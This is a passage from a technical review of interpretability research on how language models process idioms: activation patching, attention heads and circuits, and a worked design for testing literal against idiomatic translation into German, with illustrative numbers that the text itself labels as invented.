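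The token sets vary in quality. For "bend over backwards", the figurative set includes "eager" and "motivated", and the literal set includes "flexible" and "stiff". But the figurative set for "up the creek" contains "new", "long" and "small", which have little to do with being in trouble. The scores also measure which reason the model predicts, which is only indirect evidence of how it would express the phrase itself.

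### Where the figurative reading enters

The main experiments use Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0. At the idiom's tokens, Oh and colleagues replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP with its average over all the idiom sentences. Replacing the attention output in layer 1 lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Replacing the MLP outputs in layers 0 to 2 also shifted the model from the figurative reading to the literal one. From layer 4 on, replacing either output had almost no effect. Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models also depended on their early layers for the figurative reading.

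Oh and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve the figurative reading and suppress the literal one. The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence for retrieval because probabilities must add up to 1, so literal tokens can gain probability just because figurative tokens lose it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the figurative tokens have a total probability of 0.5, the literal tokens 0.25 and all other tokens 0.25. If the figurative tokens lose 0.30 and the rest share it in proportion, the literal tokens gain 0.15 even though nothing was suppressing them. Examining the logits of the figurative and literal tokens separately would show whether the literal tokens gain anything beyond this.

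The flat result after layer 4 also supports only limited conclusions, because removing what a late layer adds at "bucket" leaves everything that earlier layers added there, and later positions can still use it.

To check whether the early layers matter specifically for idioms, Oh and colleagues repeated the removals on the paraphrases. Removing the MLP in layer 0 damaged all three kinds of sentence, so that layer seems to process word meaning in general. In layer 1, the damage was significantly greater for the idioms. Steering experiments also suggest that early layers matter. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) added steering vectors to Llama 3.1 8B while it interpreted idioms. The best layer was typically the third or fourth, though it varied with the language and task.

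### Idiomatic heads and the transplant

Oh and colleagues then removed the model's 512 attention heads one at a time. They looked for heads whose removal lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one, and called the top 20 "idiomatic heads". Eighteen of these are in layers 0 to 3.

To test whether the heads are sufficient as well as necessary, Oh and colleagues ran the model on the literal paraphrase and replaced the activations of the idiomatic heads and early MLPs with those from the idiom sentence. In the example, "kick the container" would receive these components' outputs from "kick the bucket". The table gives the mean changes, with standard deviations in brackets.

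| Components transplanted | Figurative score | Literal score |
|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic heads and early MLPs | +0.17 (0.49) | −0.29 (0.58) |
| Random components | −0.008 (0.09) | −0.005 (0.11) |

On average, the transplant moved the model towards the figurative reading, and the random transplant had no effect. But some idioms must have moved the other way, because the standard deviations are too large. A score can't change by more than 1, so if every idiom had moved in the expected direction, the standard deviations could be at most 0.38 for the figurative score and 0.45 for the literal one.

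The random control is also weak, because only four of the 20 random heads that Oh and colleagues list are in layers 0 to 3. The rest are in layers where removing all the attention at the idiom had almost no effect, so transplanting them was unlikely to do much. Random heads from layers 0 to 3 would be a fairer comparison.

The early MLPs at "bucket" also process the word's ordinary meaning. Inserting their outputs partly turns "kick the container" back into "kick the bucket", and restoring the idiom's wording should also restore its figurative reading. The transplant therefore shows that these components carry enough information to shift the reading, but not that they handle only idioms.

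### Two routes to the next word

The last position, "so", can receive information about the idiom straight from the idiom's own tokens or in stages, through a token in between. Oh and colleagues distinguish the routes like this:

```
"kick the bucket" ---> "because" ---> "so" ---> next word
        |                              ^
        |                              |
        +------------------------------+
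```

The upper line shows the intermediate route, which passes through the word right after the idiom. The lower line shows the direct route, which bypasses that word. The researchers propose that the intermediate route favours the figurative reading and the direct route favours the literal one.

For each idiom, Oh and colleagues found the other idioms with the most similar activations at "because". They then used a separate sentence-embedding model to check whether the paraphrases of those idioms were also similar to each other. After layer 4, the activations at "because" matched the figurative paraphrases better than the literal ones. At the last position, the literal match was still competitive with the figurative one, so they suspected that literal information was reaching that position by a route other than "because".

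They used four patches to test this. For the intermediate route, they replaced the activation at "because" with the one from a paraphrase. For the direct route, they replaced the activations at the idiom and restored the original activation at "because", so that the change could reach the last position only by bypassing that word. The largest changes at any layer were:

| Position patched | Source of the patch | Figurative score | Literal score |
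|---|---|---|---|
| "Because" | Figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| "Because" | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Idiom, with "because" restored | Figurative paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Idiom, with "because" restored | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The patches at "because" had their effect in the middle layers, roughly 4 to 10. The other three models showed the same preferences.

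The losses are the most useful numbers here because they indicate how much of a reading the original activation supplied. On the direct route, replacing the idiom's activations lowered the literal score by up to 0.25 and the figurative score by only 0.10, which supports the claim that this route favours the literal reading. At "because", the losses were almost equal, at 0.09 for the literal reading and 0.10 for the figurative. Oh and colleagues emphasise that a figurative patch at "because" raised the figurative score by 0.17, but the patch should have made little difference if that position already carried mainly the figurative reading.

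A more cautious description is that the literal reading depends mostly on the direct route, while the figurative reading depends on both routes about equally. Even with "because" held fixed, the "direct" route may not be entirely direct, since information could pass through "he was", which also stands between the idiom and the last position. "Die" and "kick the bucket" also differ in length, which makes the patches at the idiom harder to interpret than those at "because".

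### What a preceding sentence changes

Context usually settles which reading a speaker intends. Oh and colleagues added a sentence before each idiom, such as "His breath rattled after every step" for the figurative reading of "kick the bucket" and "The vending machine ate his coins" for the literal one. They kept only the cases in which the context moved the model in the right direction, so the results describe successful disambiguation. They then repeated the removals at the idiom, with these largest changes:

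| Context | Part removed | Figurative score | Literal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative | Early MLPs | −0.62 | +0.66 |
| Figurative | Early attention | −0.33 | +0.48 |
| Literal | MLP in layer 1 | −0.33 | +0.09 |
| Literal | Earliest attention layers | −0.32 | +0.16 |

The third row shows that the model retrieves the figurative reading even when the context is literal. The figurative tokens lost 0.33 in probability on average, so their average probability must have been at least 0.33 to begin with, despite the vending machine in the context.

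When the context was literal, removing attention in layers 3 to 7 had the opposite effect, raising the figurative score and lowering the literal one. Attention in these layers therefore seems to bring in the context that corrects the first reading.

A more selective patch supports this. Where the idiom's tokens attend to earlier words, Oh and colleagues kept the idiom's queries but replaced the keys and values (the vectors a head copies) with those from the other context. With a literal context, the swap weakened the literal reading mainly in layers 2 to 6, while with a figurative context it had an effect from layer 0. The model therefore uses the context from the start, rather than after finishing one reading, and does more processing in later layers when the context conflicts with the idiom's usual meaning.

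### Circuits for eight idioms

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) studies an earlier step, how the words of an idiom combine to form its figurative meaning. It applies a form of path patching to Gemma 2 2B and compares three strings: an idiom such as "That was a piece of cake", a corrupted version such as "That was a slice of cake", and a statement of the meaning, "That was easy".

The score is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the idiom's last token and at the end of "That was easy", both taken at layer 4 or 5. For "a piece of cake", the similarity reached about 0.6 by layer 4, while the corrupted versions stayed below about 0.45. Working backwards from that layer, Gomes replaced each connection with its value from the corrupted run. Gomes kept the replacement if it changed the similarity by less than a threshold, and otherwise counted the connection as part of the circuit.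 Gomes repeated this with several substitutes for each key word, such as "chunk" for "piece" and "pie" for "cake", and merged the results.

In the eight circuits, attention heads combined information from the idiom's words mainly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Head 0 in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms. Patching its connections lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20. For "a piece of cake", the most important head was head 5 in layer 1. Gomes calls heads that recur across idioms "Idiom Heads".

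These heads seem to match the words of each idiom separately, rather than respond to a general signal that a phrase is an idiom. For four idioms of the same form, Gomes computed the dot products between the queries and keys of head 0 in layer 2, which determine how strongly one word attends to another. "Bucket" scored 72 with "kicked" but 10 with "missed", while "boat" scored 70 with "missed" and 18 with "kicked". This one head matched the words of all four idioms, with scores of 70 to 81 for words from the same idiom and 0 to 50 for words from different idioms.

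Gomes also found that early processing can strengthen later attention within an idiom, and calls this effect "augmented reception". Replacing "piece" with "chunk" changed the query that a layer 2 head formed at "cake", because earlier layers had already combined "cake" with the noun before it.

Nearly all of this processing took place at the idiom's last word. Part of the reason is that a decoder-only model can't attend to later tokens, so the vector at "piece" is the same whether the phrase ends in "cake" or "paper". During translation, a head that reads only from "piece" can't supply the idiom's meaning, so the model has to get it from "cake" or a later token. Both readings can be available in the same prompt simply because different positions hold different information.

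Gomes agrees with Oh and colleagues that early layers assemble the figurative meaning and that a small number of early heads contribute disproportionately. They used different models and very different scores, which makes the agreement more convincing. They disagree somewhat about suppression. Gomes found only weak components that work against the figurative meaning, and none were consistent across idioms. But Gomes's score measures only closeness to the figurative meaning, so it would miss a component that suppressed the literal reading without changing that closeness.

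The circuits are also incomplete by design. Gomes traced only the connections between tokens, although the conversion from literal to figurative meaning probably happens largely in the MLPs, which process one token at a time. The published circuits also omit heads that Gomes judged not to link the idiom's words, and these pruned circuits don't generally reproduce the full model's behaviour. Gomes also didn't test whether the circuits affect the model's output.

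### Idioms in dedicated translation systems

The older study, *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022), examines encoder-decoder models that translate from English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian and Spanish. The encoder processes the whole English sentence, and the decoder then writes the translation while attending to the encoder's output. Unlike a decoder-only model, the encoder can use later words when it computes each word's vector, so in "a piece of cake" the vector at "piece" can already reflect "cake".

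The data were about 37,000 English sentences containing 1,482 idioms, with labels for figurative and literal use. Dankers and colleagues classified a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's key words, usually a noun, and otherwise as a paraphrase. A translation classified as a paraphrase could still be incorrect. By this measure, the systems translated 76% to 82% of figurative idioms word for word. Human annotators agreed with 75% to 88% of the paraphrase labels for figurative idioms, depending on the language.

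When a system paraphrased a figurative idiom, the idiom's words attended more to each other and less to the context in the encoder than when the system translated a literal phrase word for word. The decoder attended less to the idiom's noun and more to the end-of-sentence marker. Dankers and colleagues infer that the encoder groups the idiom into a unit and that the decoder relies less on the individual source words to produce the paraphrase.

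They tested the first part by blocking attention to one word and measuring how far the vectors of other words changed. When the idiom was figurative, blocking a noun in the idiom affected the rest of the idiom more, and blocking a noun in the context affected the idiom less. This confirms the grouping only within the encoder, because they measured changes in the vectors and not in the translation.

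Their main intervention did change translations. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the vectors of a figurative idiom's words, whether the system would paraphrase the idiom or translate it word for word. If the unit vector $w$ is the direction that the classifier uses, they removed it from each vector $h$:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

They then trained a new classifier on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until they had trained 50 classifiers. They removed these directions from the idiom's tokens in layers 0 to 4 of the encoder and retranslated the sentences that the system had paraphrased. As a comparison, they repeated the procedure with classifiers that predicted whether the idiom's words were more or less frequent than average. The table shows the percentage of paraphrases that became word-for-word translations, averaged over idioms.

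| Target language | Paraphrase information removed | Word-frequency information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 36 | 34 |
| German | 33 | 33 |
| Swedish | 27 | 27 |
| Danish | 32 | 27 |
| French | 37 | 30 |
| Italian | 39 | 34 |
| Spanish | 40 | 30 |

In one Danish example, the removal changed the translation of "across the board" from "over hele linjen", an idiom with the same meaning, to "på tværs af bestyrelsen", which means "across the board of directors". Neither of the two more recent studies tried to change the reading of an idiom within a translation.

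The comparison weakens the result considerably, however, because removing information about word frequency worked equally well for German and Swedish, and the advantage for the other languages was at most 10 percentage points. Dankers and colleagues conclude that idiomatic translations are brittle, and that the systems revert to word-for-word translation when they lose information. The experiment only turned paraphrases into literal translations, not the reverse, so it doesn't show that the removed directions are sufficient to produce an idiomatic translation.

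### Competing readings and separate circuits

Two circuits, or sets of components and connections, are separate if each maintains its reading when the researcher removes the other. Oh and colleagues provide part of the evidence for separate circuits. Removing early components lowers the figurative score and raises the literal one, and under a literal context, removing attention in layers 3 to 7 does the reverse. But the second result may come from heads that carry information from the context. If removing them stops the model from using the sentence about the vending machine, the literal reading should weaken whether or not it has its own circuit.

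The two routes don't supply the missing evidence, because they run between token positions and aren't sets of components. The model applies the same weights at every position, and a single attention head at "so" can read from both "bucket" and "because". Oh and colleagues patched whole activations along these routes without identifying which heads read them, so the routes may share most of their components.

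A simpler account fits much of the evidence. The model may always build a reading from the individual words, and early layers may add a stored figurative meaning when they detect an idiom. Removing the figurative meaning would leave the literal reading, as happened in both Llama and the translation systems. Even a nonspecific disturbance could remove the figurative meaning, which would explain the word-frequency results. The literal reading would then come from ordinary language processing and need no special circuit.

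It is also unclear how much of the routing would carry over to a translation prompt, where the idiom might be followed by a full stop or a quotation mark instead of "because". Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, offer some evidence that punctuation can serve as an intermediate position. They patched between sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" in prompts for classifying a sentence as literal or metaphorical. Apart from the word that differed and the final position, the most influential activations were at the full stop and the token before it. Because the task is classification, though, the activation at the full stop may encode the label "metaphoric" without encoding the metaphor's meaning.

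In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues asked models to define adjectives and steered them between literal and metaphorical readings. When steered toward the metaphorical reading, Llama 3.1 8B defined "icy", describing a pavement, as "extremely cold and unfriendly". At the strength that worked best overall, the simpler of their two methods turned 44% of this model's literal definitions into metaphorical ones, but only 3% of metaphorical definitions into literal ones. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a warm coffee is easy to take metaphorically, while a warm welcome is hard to take literally. An intervention that works in one direction may therefore fail in the other because of the phrase rather than the model's mechanism.

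### The gap in the evidence on translation

As of December 2026, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied activation patching to idioms in a translation prompt. The closest studies read out a model's representations, measure its attention, or steer it in a different task.

*It's Not a Walk in the Park!* (2025) examines speech and text translation systems with DecoderLens, a method that produces a translation from each intermediate layer of the encoder. For a Russian idiom about still waters, the speech system Whisper produced a partially correct translation from layer 31 and a literal one from layer 32, the last layer. Across the examples, the speech systems tended towards literal translations of idioms and improved little in the higher layers. DecoderLens shows how the output changes with depth, but not which components cause the change. R'baiti et al. train probes on each layer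 to see whether a model's representations separate figurative meanings from literal translations, but they do not intervene on the representations either.

Steering experiments, which change a model's activations directly, suggest that the tendency to write figuratively is partly shared across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors from idioms, metaphors, irony and sarcasm in one language and added them while a model continued a plain sentence in another. The share of outputs with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4%, averaged over 408 combinations. An average of the vectors from other languages worked at least as well as the language's own vector. But these vectors encourage a type of expression without specifying its meaning, so adding them during translation might produce an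 idiom with the wrong meaning.

*G-IdiomAlign* comes closest to testing translation itself. Qwen3-8B received an idiom in one language and had to produce an equivalent idiom in another, with or without an English explanation of the meaning. Annotators classified 189 usable outputs in each condition.

| Output | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53 | 123 |
| Literal, word for word | 60 | 6 |
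| Right meaning, but not an idiom | 40 | 30 |
| Other wrong meaning | 36 | 30 |

The explanation almost eliminated the literal translations. This suggests that the model often translated literally because it had not retrieved the idiom's meaning, not because it could not express that meaning in the other language. However, the explanation also gave the model an ordinary English phrase, so the model may have translated that phrase instead of the idiom.

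The study also compared the most salient attention heads in the two conditions and found a Jaccard index of only 0.32, against 0.90 for the most salient layers. When the prompt included the explanation, median attention to it was slightly higher for correct outputs (0.07) than for wrong ones (0.06). *G-IdiomAlign* treats these attention measurements as correlations. The different heads may have caused the better translations, or they may only have been processing the extra text in the prompt.

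## Testing literal against idiomatic translation: a worked design

A study that patches idioms inside a translation prompt could follow the design below. It is an illustration, and every number without a published source is invented. A model with public weights translates "He kicked the bucket" into German after one of two contexts:

- The old farmer was very ill. He kicked the bucket.
- The old farmer was very angry. He kicked the bucket.

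The first context suggests that he died and the second that he kicked a pail. The prompt starts with a few worked examples without idioms, followed by the context in English and an instruction to translate only the second sentence into German.

The contexts differ by one word, and the idiom has the same form in both. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, note that literal examples in older datasets often change the idiom's wording, as in "He kicked the tin bucket angrily". A model can then identify the literal use without using the context. Their own dataset keeps the form fixed, but its literal sentences average 15.4 words and its figurative ones 28.1, so a patch between them would confound the reading with sentence length. Writing the contexts in matched pairs avoids both problems.

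### Scoring the possible translations

A translator has several ways to deal with an idiom. Dankers and colleagues list five: an idiom of the same meaning and form, an idiom of the same meaning but different form, a copy of the original, a paraphrase, or nothing at all. For this sentence, three outputs matter most:

- Literal: "Er trat gegen den Eimer" ("He kicked the bucket", with his foot).
- Plain paraphrase: "Er starb" ("He died").
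- Equivalent German idiom: "Er gab den Löffel ab" ("He handed over the spoon"), which the dictionary PONS defines as "sterben", to die, and marks as vulgar and euphemistic.

The paraphrase and the German idiom both express the figurative meaning, so both count as idiomatic here.

All three translations begin with "Er" ("He"), so the first word can't distinguish the readings. A patch that changed the probability of "Er" would likely have changed the language or the subject. The researcher therefore adds "Er" to the prompt and scores what comes next.

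Even the second word doesn't always settle the reading. "Er gab" can continue as "den Löffel ab" or as "dem Eimer einen Tritt" ("the bucket a kick"). Each reading also has several valid wordings, and a patch that moved probability from "starb" to "gab den Löffel ab" would look like a loss of the figurative meaning if the score covered only "starb". So each reading needs a set of continuations, each long enough to rule out the other reading. In the "ill" context, the model might give these probabilities:

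| Reading | Continuation after "Er" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic | starb | 0.35 |
| Idiomatic | gab den Löffel | 0.15 |
| Idiomatic | ist gestorben ("has died") | 0.06 |
| Idiomatic | biss ins Gras ("bit into the grass") | 0.04 |
| Literal | trat gegen | 0.15 |
| Literal | stieß den Eimer ("knocked the bucket") | 0.03 |
| Literal | gab dem Eimer | 0.02 |

The probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities under teacher forcing. No continuation in the table is the beginning of another, so the researcher can add them up without counting anything twice. The totals for the two sets, $I$ (idiomatic) and $L$ (literal), give the score

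$$S = \ln\frac{I}{L}$$

Here $I = 0.60$, $L = 0.20$ and the log-odds $S$ are $\ln 3 = 1.10$. Suppose the "angry" context gives the reverse, $I = 0.20$ and $L = 0.60$, so $S = -1.10$.

Oh and colleagues built their sets automatically, and some of the words had little to do with the idiom. For translation, a safer method is to sample a few hundred outputs from the model in both contexts and have a German speaker sort them. This also catches wordings the researcher didn't think of.

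Separate subtotals for the paraphrase and the German idiom are useful. An intervention could reduce "gab den Löffel" from 0.15 to 0.01 and raise "starb" from 0.35 to 0.49. The total would stay at 0.60 because the model would still convey the meaning, but it would have lost most of its tendency to translate an idiom with an idiom.

### Choosing the idioms

The researcher needs a list of idioms to support a general claim. Each idiom must have a plausible literal use and a German equivalent that differs from the word-for-word translation. "Hand in hand" fails the second condition, because the German is "Hand in Hand" in either sense.

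The model must also translate each idiom correctly in both contexts, because patching requires two different readings. This requirement may remove most of the list. When Mi and colleagues asked models to label idioms in sentences as literal or figurative, Llama 3 8B labelled 77% of sentences correctly, but it got every sentence right for only 34% of the 402 idioms. Llama 3.1 405B, the best model in their main comparison, did so for 60%. Each idiom had about five sentences, so a test with one sentence per context would remove fewer idioms.

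Some models fail more often on literal uses of an idiom, others on figurative uses. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* tested comprehension with multiple-choice questions. On Chinese, Japanese and Russian idioms, GPT-5.2 chose the right meaning for 97% of figurative uses but only 35% of literal ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar gap. The models were asked what the phrase means, and that wording may have led them to choose the idiom's dictionary definition. Dankers and colleagues found the opposite weakness in dedicated translation systems, which translated most figurative idioms word for word.

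This study needs a stricter filter than the one Oh and colleagues used. They kept an idiom if each context made its own reading more likely than the other context did. An idiom with an idiomatic probability of 0.10 after "ill" and 0.05 after "angry" could pass that test even if the model would translate it literally both times. Here, the idiomatic set should be more probable than the literal set in the first context and less probable in the second, and the full translations should also be correct.

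Suppose 130 of 400 idioms remain after screening. The researcher randomly assigns 90 to the search for components and sets aside the other 40. The findings will apply only to idioms the model already handles well. An idiom that the model always translates literally may fail for a different reason, such as the model never having learned its meaning.

### Two pairs of prompts

Comparing the "ill" and "angry" prompts can reveal components that use the context to select a reading, but it would miss a component that retrieves the meaning "die" whenever the idiom appears, because that component's output would be the same in both runs. Such components may well exist, since Oh and colleagues found that Llama retrieves the figurative reading even in a literal context.

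A second pair keeps the context and changes the idiom:

- The old farmer was very ill. He kicked the bucket.
- The old farmer was very ill. He kicked the pail.

Replacing "bucket" with "pail" removes the idiom but keeps the literal German translation the same, because both words translate as "Eimer". Gomes made the same kind of change in English, replacing "a piece of cake" with "a slice of cake". The researcher should first check that the model translates the "pail" sentence literally, because it might treat the phrase as a playful version of the idiom. The two nouns should also have the same number of tokens.

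### Screening and patching

Integrated gradients can then rank the attention heads and MLPs for each pair by their estimated effect on $S$, averaged over the 90 idioms. The ranking should cover the idiom's last word, where earlier studies found most of the figurative processing, as well as the punctuation after it and "Er" at the end of the prompt. The researcher patches the top 20 heads and 20 random heads from outside the top 20, in case integrated gradients underestimated their effect.

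Every patch runs in both directions. Suppose inserting one head's output from the "ill" run into the "angry" run raises the idiomatic probability from 0.20 to 0.40 and lowers the literal probability from 0.60 to 0.40. The log-odds of the idiomatic translation rise from −1.10 to 0, half of the 2.20 gap between the runs. The reverse patch takes the "ill" run from 0.60 idiomatic and 0.20 literal to 0.40 each, also half of the gap. The head's output is therefore enough to move the log-odds halfway towards either reading, and the idiomatic probability rises in the first patch and falls in the second, as expected.

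The head might still have nothing to do with idioms and only carry the information that the farmer is ill, which makes any mention of death more likely. To test this, the researcher replaces the idiom with "He kicked the chair" in both contexts and repeats the patch. If the probability of "starb" rises here too, the head is carrying information about the topic rather than affecting how the idiom is interpreted.

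Patching one component at a time will miss components that have an effect only together, so the best candidates also need to be patched as a group. Suppose ten heads remain after these tests.

### Why a ratio misleads

Next, the researcher ablates the ten heads in the "ill" context to see whether the idiomatic translation depends on them. The researcher should replace each head's output with its average over the "pail" sentences and similar altered idioms, so that the replacement doesn't preserve a signal that an idiom is present.

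Two very different outcomes produce the same log-odds:

| | Idiomatic | Literal | Anything else | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| After ablation, outcome A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 |
| After ablation, outcome B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.88 | −1.10 |

The calculation gives $\ln(0.20/0.60) = -1.10$ for A and $\ln(0.03/0.09) = -1.10$ for B, so the literal reading is now three times as likely as the idiomatic one in both cases. But the model has switched readings only in A. In B, the ablation has mostly stopped it from producing either translation. Continuations in neither set now have 88% of the probability, and the literal translation is less than half as likely as before.

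The two outcomes separate when the researcher reports the change in each reading's log-probability:

$$\text{A:}\quad \ln\frac{0.20}{0.60} = -1.10 \ \text{ (idiomatic)}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.60}{0.20} = +1.10 \ \text{ (literal)}$$

$$\text{B:}\quad \ln\frac{0.03}{0.60} = -3.00 \ \text{ (idiomatic)}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.09}{0.20} = -0.80 \ \text{ (literal)}$$

In both lines, subtracting the second number from the first gives −2.20, so the log-odds fall by the same amount. The sign of the literal change distinguishes the two cases. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this problem for any score based on a difference of logits, and summing over sets of continuations doesn't remove it.

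The 0.88 in outcome B also needs checking, because some of it could come from good translations that the sets left out, such as "verschied", a formal word for "died". Sampling the model's continuations would show whether the ablation caused damage or the sets were too small.

Averaging over idioms can hide the difference again. If half of the idioms behaved like A and half like B, the means would be 0.115 idiomatic, 0.345 literal and 0.54 for anything else, which would not match any individual idiom. Separate counts of the idioms that switch, collapse and stay the same are better.

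### Whole translations

So far the researcher has inserted "Er" and measured probabilities. The model should now write the whole sentence freely, including the first word, with the ablation still in place. Only this step can reveal a translation that starts in the wrong language or becomes nonsense after a plausible verb.

The keyword rule that Dankers and colleagues used would count any output containing "Eimer" as literal and any other as a paraphrase. The paraphrase category is too broad for this study because it would include "Er starb", an empty output, a nonsensical sentence about a spoon, and "Er trat gegen den Kübel", which is literal but uses another word for bucket. A keyword search can find the obvious literal cases, and a German speaker should sort the rest.

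In a clean switch, the idiom's translation changes and the rest of the sentence stays much the same. Dankers and colleagues give a German example with "has broken new ground". Before their intervention, the system wrote "hat am Standort neue Wege eingeschlagen" ("has taken new paths at the site"). Afterwards it wrote "einen neuen Boden eingeschlagen", which translates "ground" literally. The rest of the published part of the sentence was unchanged. Across all the German translations that switched, the BLEU score between the old and new versions was 68. A much lower score in this study would suggest that the ablation changed more of the sentence than the idiom.

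For larger samples, the researcher will want an automatic judge. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* found only three judges that consistently rated idiomatic translations above literal ones, namely two versions of MetricX-24-Hybrid (XL and XXL) and the language model Gemma-4-31B. An older metric, wmt22-cometkiwi-da, scored literal translations 22% higher on average in French and 9% higher in Spanish. For passages where only some of the idioms switch, Gemma-4-31B is the best choice because it alone reliably ranked mixtures of literal and idiomatic sentences. The comparison did not include German, so the researcher should first test the judge on German pairs whose correct order is known.

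### New idioms and a second language

The ten heads came from a search over 90 idioms and may partly reflect quirks of those idioms. The researcher therefore fixes the list of heads and the definition of a switch, then runs the ablation and the patches once on the 40 idioms set aside. All sentences with the same idiom must be in the same group. If "kick the bucket" appeared in both groups, a head that responds only to the word "bucket" would pass the test. Dankers and colleagues took the same precaution with their classifiers.

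The prompts should also be more varied at this stage, and could include longer contexts, female and plural subjects, and other tenses. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences for finding components and a wide range of prompts for confirming them. The researcher can also replace the value of every component *outside* the list with its value from the opposite context. If the translation stays idiomatic, the listed heads are enough; otherwise, the list leaves out something that the idiomatic reading depends on.

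Spanish would be a practical second target language. The idiom dataset in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* pairs literal and idiomatic Spanish translations for 38 English sentences, more than for any other language, though the researcher would still have to write the contexts. The scoring has to change a little because Spanish usually omits "he", so the translations can differ from the first word. The idiomatic reading could be "Murió" ("He died") or "Estiró la pata" ("He stretched his leg", an idiom for dying), while the physical kick would be "Pateó el cubo".

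If the same ten heads switch the reading in both German and Spanish, they probably affect how the model reads the English phrase. If they switch it only in German, they may help to produce particular German expressions. Success in both languages still wouldn't show that the heads handle idioms in general, because the source is always English. Testing that would require starting from German or Spanish idioms.

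### Controls

Four controls apply to every ablation, and the first three to the patches as well:

- Random heads from the same layers. The researcher draws 100 sets of ten heads with the same number from each layer as the chosen set. Suppose that the chosen heads switch 28 of the 40 idioms and the random sets switch between 1 and 9. The random result need not be zero, because even unrelated damage can make a translation literal, as in the word-frequency comparison by Dankers and colleagues. Lasnier and colleagues drew new random heads for each output, which gives a fair average but hides how much one set differs from another. Keeping each set fixed for all 40 idioms shows that spread.
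- Non-idiomatic sentences. "He kicked the chair" should stay literal in both contexts, and "He died" should still become "Er starb". If the model can no longer write "starb" for "He died", the ablation has removed a word it needs, not a reading of the idiom.
- Target-language accuracy. A language classifier checks that the output is still German. "Er starb" gives a classifier very little to go on, so this check should include longer sentences.
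- General translation quality. The researcher translates several hundred ordinary sentences before and after the ablation and compares their quality scores.

The last control should also measure literalness, because the heads might make all translations freer, not only those of idioms. In an example from Raunak and colleagues, the English headline "Time is running out for Iran nuclear deal, Germany says" ends with the speaker. A dedicated translation system kept that order in German, while GPT-3.5 began with "Deutschland sagt" ("Germany says"). If the ablation makes the model follow English word order more closely in sentences like this, its effect on idioms may be part of a general shift towards literal translation.

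### Reading the results

The table lists the main patterns after ablation in the "ill" context. The pattern in the first row counts as a switch only if the four controls show no comparable effect.

| Result | What it suggests | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The reading switches: idiomatic falls, literal rises, and the output is good German | The heads help to supply or select the idiomatic reading, and the literal one can do without them | In the "angry" context, look for heads whose removal makes the translation idiomatic |
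| Both readings fall, but the output is still German | General damage, or valid translations missing from the sets | Sort a sample of the new outputs, then ablate fewer heads or insert their outputs from the matching "pail" run instead of an average |
| The output is in the wrong language | The heads help to set the output language | Judge whether the output is literal or idiomatic in its own language, then patch between prompts that differ only in the target language |
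| Nothing changes | The heads are unnecessary here, or other components make up for their loss | Ablate them together with other likely candidates, then patch the whole residual stream at the same positions |

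## What a changed translation does and does not establish

Even a well-controlled intervention with a clear result may not support the conclusion a researcher draws from it, because the conclusion usually depends on a further assumption about how the model works. Researchers have recently tested several of these assumptions, mostly on tasks other than translation.

### When removing a component changes nothing

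A model that translates just as well without a certain head may still use that head to translate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a reason to suspect this in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the logit of the most likely answer, and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The second number should be at least as large as the first, because the replacement also disrupts whatever later layers do with the output, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

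Later layers partly compensated for what was removed. For example, after the researchers removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. As a hypothetical example, suppose a layer contributes 3 to the logit. If removing it makes a later attention layer add 1.5 more and the MLPs subtract 0.7 less, the logit falls by only 3 − 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8.

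Part of this compensation may come from corrections that layers make even in an undamaged model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen2, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2, so for two vectors of equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The correction also grew or shrank with the strength of the previous layer's output. Removing a layer would therefore leave the next one with less to cancel, and the total loss would be smaller than expected even without a backup.

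GPT-2, which many standard circuit results come from, does not show this pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, colons and line breaks are among the tokens with the most corrections. Translation experiments often patch at such tokens. Brinton and colleagues, for example, patch at the colon before the translation.

A model may also have an entire second route to the same answer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which Llama 3.1 8B completes with "German". They looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the vector at the name. To test a set, they passed the vector through only those layers and filled the layers in between with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it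 could do without the skipped layers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
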